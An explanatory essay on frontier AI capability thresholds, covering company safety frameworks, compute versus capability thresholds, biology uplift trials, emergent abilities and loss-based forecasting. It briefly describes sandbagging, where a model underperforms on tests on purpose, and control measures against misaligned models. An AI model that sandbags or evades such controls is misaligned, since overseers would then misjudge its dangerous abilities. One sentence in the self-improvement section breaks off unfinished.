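# How well dangerous AI capability thresholds can be predicted, and how far safeguards can be trusted near them

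## How capability thresholds are meant to work

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. These thresholds concern abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, began publishing such thresholds in 2023 and 2024. Safeguards are any measures for preventing harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting what it can access, and protecting the files that contain it from theft.

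A threshold protects people only if the developer finds out that a model has reached it and the safeguards then work on a model that capable. Researchers disagree about how reliable the detection and the safeguards are.

### A promise with a condition attached

Capability thresholds are based on if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives the general form: if a model turns out to have ability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

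The primer works through one example, an AI model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The dangerous ability is giving advice that would leave a malicious person with a substantial chance (above 10 percent, say) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from extracting the advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get hold of it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or keep it.

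The rest of the commitment depends on the storage condition. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, can retrain it until it stops refusing. Once the weights leak, even perfect refusals on the company's website offer little protection. For the same reason, the commitment is hard to reconcile with open models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose.

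Capability thresholds have political appeal because people who expect a dangerous ability next year and people who never expect it can sign the same commitment. The sceptics can agree to it because they expect it to require little beyond some testing. Thresholds also help companies plan, since security and misuse teams can work backwards from the date they expect the ability to arrive. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends thresholds much more for harms that someone can prevent in advance than for harms that build up over many small incidents.

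OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) builds that limit into its criteria for choosing which abilities to track. The company tracks an ability only if the route to harm is plausible, the harm is severe, the danger is new compared with older tools, the damage is immediate or irreversible, and the ability is measurable. OpenAI does not set thresholds for nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can study the subject fully outside classified settings. It lists nuclear weapons as a subject for further research.

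### One cycle, from training to decision

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the company first asks whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards do not already address. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as much more capable agents that only its own staff will use. If forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release, the company tests it at a chosen checkpoint during development.

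The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do at full effort and with good tools. OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. This work is called elicitation, and OpenAI does it because a determined adversary would take the same trouble to get what they want from the model. The company runs automated tests first, and for each one it has set in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached the threshold.

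Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. It weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, rather than relying on the scores alone.

If the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report follows. It lists each way the harm could occur, the safeguard against it, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may overrule the panel. A board committee provides oversight.

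OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and judges its own safeguards. Outside evaluators take part when it decides a release warrants it. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better tools and prompts after release. A finding that a model is below a threshold therefore applies only to the methods used at the time.

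### The tiers and where they came from

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI safety levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Each higher level has stricter requirements. At ASL-3, for instance, Anthropic must make it unlikely that attackers without state backing could steal the model's weights, and must have strong protections against misuse. Before a complete rewrite in February 2026, the policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had passed them and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

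OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a framework that graded risk on four levels, from low to critical. It could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The 2025 version kept the top two levels but applied them to capability instead of risk. A High capability significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical capability creates an unprecedented way of causing such harm.

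Under OpenAI's thresholds for biology, a model at High gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A model at Critical could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of creating a threat without people. For AI research, a model at High has an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

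At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. (For AI research, High requires only the security controls.) At Critical, it requires safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In April 2025, the company had not yet worked out what safeguards would be sufficient for Critical, so its rule for a model at that level was to halt further development until it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company first designated a model Critical in September 2026, when it gave Astra that rating for cybersecurity.

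Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, names critical capability levels at which a model may pose severe risks. As the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, the first version was looser than rival frameworks in that it listed possible safeguards without tying them to particular levels, and left the company to choose case by case. It provided for a pause if a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, but the company could instead use extra protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests.

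At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which risks would be intolerable without safeguards and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model. They were to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) finds the same two parts in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: a dangerous level set in advance, and a duty to add protection or stop. It also notes that 17 Chinese developers have made comparable promises.

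### Why developers chose ability as the measure

Compute thresholds are based on how much computation is used to train a model, capability thresholds on what the trained model can do, and risk thresholds on the estimated probability and size of harm.

Governments first based their thresholds on training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold at 10^25. Compute is useful to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an inspector can check it afterwards, and a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* broadly favours such thresholds, but recommends them only as a filter to pick out models for closer inspection.

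However, a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. The same article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take a sixteenth of that in three years, roughly 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

Hooker (2024) criticizes compute thresholds much more harshly in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker notes, for example, that the language model Aya 23 8B easily outperforms the older BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. Training compute also leaves out the extra computation a model can do while answering, which may change its capabilities. Hooker found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. A good justification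 was probably impossible, because nobody knew much about which abilities appear at which scale.

Thresholds would ideally be based on risk. Aviation regulators set a maximum chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, for example, but they have long records of flights and failures. Nobody has such records for frontier AI. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, therefore presents capability as the workable compromise, closer to actual harm than compute and easier to measure than risk. That is a fair account of why most developers chose it, though capability may still be hard to measure. A capability threshold also ignores the setting, even though the same model may be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another.

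The law still uses compute thresholds, and companies work with both compute and capability measures. OpenAI relies on statutory compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with legal duties in mind, but not in its Preparedness Framework.

### Misuse by people and unwanted action by the model

A capable model can do harm because a person uses it for something harmful, or because the model itself acts in ways nobody wanted. The second case is usually called misalignment. The same ability can be dangerous in both ways, but the safeguards differ.

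OpenAI lists several safeguards against malicious users: refusals that hold up against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its restrictions), monitoring that catches abusers before they do much harm, and access limited to people it has reason to trust. It lists others against a misaligned model: evidence that the model cannot carry out the harm alone; evidence that it follows human values and instructions; oversight that detects and blocks harmful actions; and a design that denies the model the permissions it would need. Monitoring, containment and access limits are called control measures when a developer applies them to the model's own conduct.

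Against misuse, a model's trained refusals provide some protection, and vetting customers adds more. Neither helps much if the model itself is the source of the danger. A malicious customer also has to wait for the product, whereas a misaligned model could do damage inside the company during training or internal use, when a rule about what must happen "before deployment" has not yet taken effect. OpenAI therefore calls for misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of models that reach its High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges protection by stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against both misuse and misalignment after release.

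Capability tests for misuse assume that the model performs as well as it can. That assumption may not hold in tests for misalignment, because a misaligned model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, OpenAI listed sandbagging as a research topic, with the fallback of assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

### Two ways to fail

The scheme can fail because the developer misses the crossing, or because the developer notices it and the safeguards do not hold. (A company can also break or rewrite its promise, but that is a problem of enforcement.) A little notation shows how the two combine. Let c be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, m the chance that the tests miss a crossing, and f the chance that the safeguards fail on a model that has crossed. If a missed crossing means no safeguards, the chance of ending up with a dangerous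 and unprotected model is

c × [m + (1 − m) × f]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests miss one crossing in five and the safeguards fail one time in ten. The term in brackets is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Perfect tests would lower it to 0.1, while perfect safeguards would lower it only to 0.2, because they wouldn't be applied to crossings the tests missed. The formula somewhat overstates the risk, since a developer may add protection early. OpenAI, for example, says it will start work on safeguards once a crossing looks likely, without waiting for a formal finding.

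Far below the threshold, c is close to zero, so neither m nor f matters much. OpenAI said in 2025 that its confidence that its models were safe to release had until then come from the models' own limitations.

Testing is also easier when a model is well below a threshold. Most evaluations use tasks that are easier than the dangerous one, because researchers can't let novices try to make a weapon with a model's help. A model that fails the easier task would almost certainly fail the dangerous one. A pass doesn't show whether the model can do the dangerous task, so the tests become inconclusive just as the result begins to matter. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement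 than it would like.

Small lapses in testing also matter more as a model nears a threshold. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. That is believable for a model well below the threshold, but the same omission with a model near it could lead the company to conclude wrongly that the model had not reached it.

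The difficulty for safeguards begins at the threshold, where they have no track record. Below it, a successful jailbreak or a gap in the monitoring exposes a model that could not have done catastrophic harm anyway, so safeguards have never been the only thing preventing such harm. The first model to cross the threshold is therefore their first real test. The difficulty probably grows beyond the threshold, especially where the danger is the model's own action, since a model with stronger hacking skills is also harder to contain.

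## Deciding which capability level counts as dangerous

Even with good tests and safeguards, a developer that sets the threshold too high leaves a dangerous model unprotected, and setting it too low means spending money and annoying customers to guard a harmless one. To choose the level, developers describe a catastrophic threat scenario, look for the step that now holds attackers back, work out what a model would have to do to get someone past it, and design a test for that ability.

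### From a scenario to a test

Someone with no training who wants to carry out an attack with a known virus needs a plan, materials, enough laboratory skill to produce the virus, and a way to release it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this person has a 10 percent chance of completing the laboratory work and a 10 percent chance of completing everything else. The whole attempt then has a 1 percent chance of success. If coaching from a model raises the chance of completing the laboratory work to 30 percent, the overall chance rises to 3 percent.

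If the model helps only with planning, which attackers already get right nine times in ten, even perfect help would raise the overall chance of success only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. The threshold should therefore be based on the model's ability to coach someone through laboratory work, which a test of general knowledge about viruses would not measure.

This reasoning depends on correctly identifying the difficult step, and biologists disagree about which step that is. A common view is that the obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain only by doing laboratory work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. If this is right, written advice gets an attacker further than most people assume, and the threshold should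 be lower.

### Working back from an acceptable risk

A developer can use the scenario to identify which ability to watch, but must still decide how much of that ability is too much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that a company or regulator set a risk threshold in advance. The company then builds a risk model, which describes how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit.

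Their main argument for a risk limit is that society cares about harm, and ability is only a proxy for it. A risk limit also gives different dangers a common unit, such as expected deaths. Without one, a company could set its biology threshold at a point that carries ten times the risk of its cybersecurity threshold without noticing. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a valuable model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that companies in 2024 mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely the harm was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

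To see how the method works, suppose that ten groups a year attempt an attack and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. The number of extra successes to expect each year is

attempts × rise in the chance of success = 10 × 0.02 = 0.2

or one extra successful attack every five years. If the regulator's limit is 0.1 a year, the model is over it. The capability threshold belongs at the level of help that would raise the chance of success to 2 percent.

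But nobody knows how many groups will try. If the number could be anywhere from 1 to 100 a year, the same model adds between 0.02 and 2 expected successes a year. To stay within the limit of 0.1, a model can raise the chance of success by up to ten percentage points if there is one attempt a year, but by only a tenth of a point if there are a hundred. A model that triples an attacker's chance from 1 percent to 3 percent is therefore well within the limit with one attempt. With a hundred, a rise from 1 percent to 1.1 percent already reaches the limit, and no practical experiment could detect so small a change.

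Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk is much harder to estimate than capability. There have been few incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence on how many malicious groups exist and what they want. A company facing a strict risk limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

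This is sensible advice, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. A capability threshold derived from a guess about the number of attackers is still partly a guess, and it looks more precise than it is.

People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, even in industries with long records. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. AI companies must also decide what to compare a model with. If each company counts its rivals' models as part of the background, each new model adds little risk by that measure while the total risk keeps growing. OpenAI avoids this in its High threshold for biology by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

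Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds themselves. They point out that when Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, the company alone had decided where the threshold was, how to tell whether a model had crossed it, and what to do next.

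### Novices in the laboratory

Biology is the best place to check the derivation, because researchers have directly tested the step that was supposed to be difficult. By early 2025, written tests suggested that models could already help a great deal. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

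Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and half from biological fields. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked four hours a day, five days a week, on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

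Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no models (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help with individual steps. In the cell task, for example, 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through almost every stage of the work, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

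In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict this result. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), and the result surprised most of them.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
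| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the work best, but their estimates were the least accurate. A company building a risk model has to rely on experts like them to estimate each step.

Still, the models may have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but only nine people finished, so the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the evidence from all five tasks, their best estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A fourfold effect like the one at the computer is therefore improbable for these models and users, but a modest effect is possible. Whether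 a modest effect is dangerous depends on the number of attackers. In the earlier example, a rise from 1 percent to 1.4 percent adds 0.004 expected successes a year with one attempt and 0.4 with a hundred.

### Why the scores and the trial disagree

The obvious explanation is that virology questions leave out the manual work. Experts also write the questions in technical language and supply the relevant details, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Many participants made limited use of the models. For example, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' study, too, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did while using them.

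The models' own mistakes were probably another large reason they didn't uplift novices in the lab. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested several wrong pieces, and then used those. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method, so as many as 41 percent of the people with a workable plan carried it out. Choosing the pieces is a computing problem, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the paper identified.

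This considerably weakens the reassuring interpretation of the trial. If bad advice was the obstacle, better models will remove it. They had not removed it completely by October 2026, when *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could plan this kind of DNA work from start to finish. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent and failed 14 of 50 protocol-writing tasks even with ten attempts at each. The models usually had the basic knowledge and could do most of the individual operations, but they did not reliably combine them into a working plan.

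METR points out that companies could once cite models' below-expert test scores as evidence of low risk. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, and a model with a high score may help people a lot in the laboratory or hardly at all. Developers need trials with people to tell the difference, but these are slow and expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about every six months as a check on the cheaper tests.

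Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would still leave out skilled users. A trained biologist can ask better questions and discard bad answers, so the same model might help them much more than a novice. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology concerns help to experts, so the trial provides almost no evidence about it. METR wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

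The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it tested the steps separately. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and connect the steps, but could take longer than eight weeks and get more practice with the models. METR does not know whether such trials overstate or understate how much models help in the real world.

### The dispute over self-improvement

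No test of AI research ability gives a clear pass or fail the way a laboratory trial does. The danger is that models will speed up AI development so much that other dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) adds that if the gains come from better algorithms, outsiders will have no warning, because the company will not need to buy more chips.

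OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this comes too late. Six months at five times the normal pace amounts to two and a half years of progress, which the essay rounds up to about three, before the company would have to stop. The superhuman scientist criterion would also give little warning, since the model would already be better at AI research than any person.

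The essay's other complaint is that nobody could tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI does not define a generation of improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or give a number for "several months". This criticism seems to me [sic]

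## Predicting a model's abilities from compute and training loss

Once a developer has chosen a threshold, it needs some warning that a model is going to reach it. Safeguards can take months to build, so a developer that learns a model has crossed the threshold only by testing the finished model must either hold it back or release it with too little protection. Before training a model, developers can forecast very accurately how well it will predict text. It is much harder to use that forecast to predict whether the model could coach a novice through building a virus.

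### What scaling laws predict

Language models learn in two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Post-training then makes the model useful, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and solved problems.

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.25 gives 1.39. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together, and the loss is also called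 "log-perplexity".

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and parameters. For compute, the curve is a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute and E is a floor on the loss, since no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants A and α from small models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues left out the floor and found an α of about 0.05. With that α, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89.

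A developer can therefore train a series of small models, fit the curve to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

### From average loss to a single skill

Training loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may affect only a small share of that text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in 10,000 comes from advice on fixing failed virology experiments. If the loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, the model has become far better at the subject, but its average loss has dropped by only 0.0001, which is too little to notice on a chart.

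To forecast a skill, a developer needs a second curve that links loss or compute to scores on a test of that skill. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on a set of coding problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, but said that other abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

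### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many cases like this. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then did much better. If dangerous abilities behave the same way, a developer could see only failures until it trains the model that crosses the threshold.

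Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring. A test that accepts only a fully correct sum gives an answer with one wrong digit the same score as gibberish. When they gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The researchers also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition models by scoring them strictly enough.

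A 20-step task illustrates their argument. If every step must succeed, and the model has the same probability r of succeeding at each step and can't repair a mistake, its chance of completing the task is r^20.

| Reliability on each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Reliability on each step rises steadily down the table, while the chance of finishing the task stays near zero and then rises sharply. A developer that ran the whole task 100 times with the weakest model would probably record no successes and learn almost nothing about how close the next models were to succeeding. Scoring each step separately would show the progress.

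However, the jump is real for an attacker. Someone who gets 19 of 20 steps right in assembling a virus has failed to make one, so the harm tracks the all-or-nothing score.

Even when a model's reliability per step improves smoothly, its success on a long task can be hard to predict. Suppose a developer forecasts a reliability of 0.95 per step, give or take 0.03. That is an excellent forecast, but the model's chance of completing a 20-step task could still be anywhere from 19 to 67 percent. The chance depends just as much on the number of steps, and nobody knows exactly how many a real attack would take. At 0.95 per step, a model completes a 10-step task 60 percent of the time and a 40-step task 13 percent of the time. Models can also notice and fix mistakes. Fixing half its errors would raise a model's reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 per step and roughly triple its chance of completing the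 20-step task.

Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit. Models of different sizes but equal loss performed about equally well, which is good evidence that loss measures something important. But the researchers identified those levels using models that had already been trained.

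Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained why even multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The probability a model assigns to the right answer rises fairly predictably with compute, but its score also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong answers offered, so a forecaster would have to predict those too. For example, a model that assigns 30 percent to the right answer gets the question right if the most probable wrong answer has 25 percent, but gets it wrong if that answer has 35 percent.

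### Predicting from models that already exist

Training a series of small models is expensive, and outsiders rarely have access to a company's own series. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used the published test scores of about 100 models. A few underlying measures of general ability accounted for nearly all the variation in those scores. Within each family of models, these measures rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, although some families gained more ability from the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues then used an S-shaped curve to predict a particular skill from general ability. Using weaker models, they closely predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions.

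Forecasts are less accurate for individual tasks than for combined scores. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) used results from existing models to forecast scores after a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. With an 18-point error, a task forecast at 40 percent could come out at 22 or 58.

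A capability threshold usually concerns a narrow set of skills, so the larger error applies. The method also needs scores from many models on the task being predicted. Such scores are available for written biology tests but not for laboratory trials with novices, because researchers have run so few of these trials.

### What happens after pretraining

Scaling laws describe the pretrained model, but models now gain much of their ability after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering.

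Epoch AI, a research group that publishes an index of AI capabilities, found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. It can't attribute the acceleration to one cause, because developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer in the same few months. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The gains from reasoning therefore seem to vary with the task, which makes it harder to adjust a forecast based on pretraining to account for them.

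Computing time at use can change the result even when the model stays the same. In the 20-step example, a model with a reliability of 0.90 finishes 12 percent of the time. If a user runs it ten times and can recognise a success, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.12)^10 = 0.72

A forecast based on loss would be the same in both cases. The advantage is smaller where checking an attempt is slow or expensive, as in a laboratory, and larger in hacking, where the attacker quickly finds out whether an attack worked.

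### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist nevertheless argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that loss was the best common measure of progress. Pachocki describes most techniques for improving models as ways of using the intelligence that models gain from learning to predict data. Loss has remained informative, whereas ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models do well on them.

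*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises OpenAI's measurements, which Pachocki published. The last column below converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct next token.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
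| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that step-by-step reasoning became productive at about GPT-4's level of loss. Below a loss of 0.8, OpenAI saw major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. Small improvements in prediction therefore had very large practical effects, but OpenAI matched the abilities to the losses afterwards. The forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 concerns future abilities but doesn't identify which ones, so a biosecurity team could not use it to decide whether to prepare.

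The timing is also uncertain. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss across OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one.

A scaling law alone does not predict a sudden acceleration, because under a power law, steady growth in compute reduces the loss by less each year. A sudden acceleration means that something else changed, such as the growth rate of compute, the algorithms or the data. The law can predict the loss from a given training run, but not when a company will be able to carry out that run.

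One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong comment, points out that OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied computing power that it previously couldn't use well. If so, the recent pace probably won't last. The average fall from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the 0.76 model in 2026 was roughly 0.06 a year, and a forecaster who accepts this explanation should give that figure more weight than 0.156.

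The measurements may also mislead. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own unpublished code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that newer models may do better on it because their training included more code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises another possible problem, which is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A total loss of 910 on a passage averages 0.91 per token over 1,000 tokens but 1.01 over 900. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, its chart may understate the progress after GPT-4.

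### A shared limit on perplexity

Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. As Abu-Fadel notes, the proposal doesn't specify the limit, the milestone or who would check compliance.

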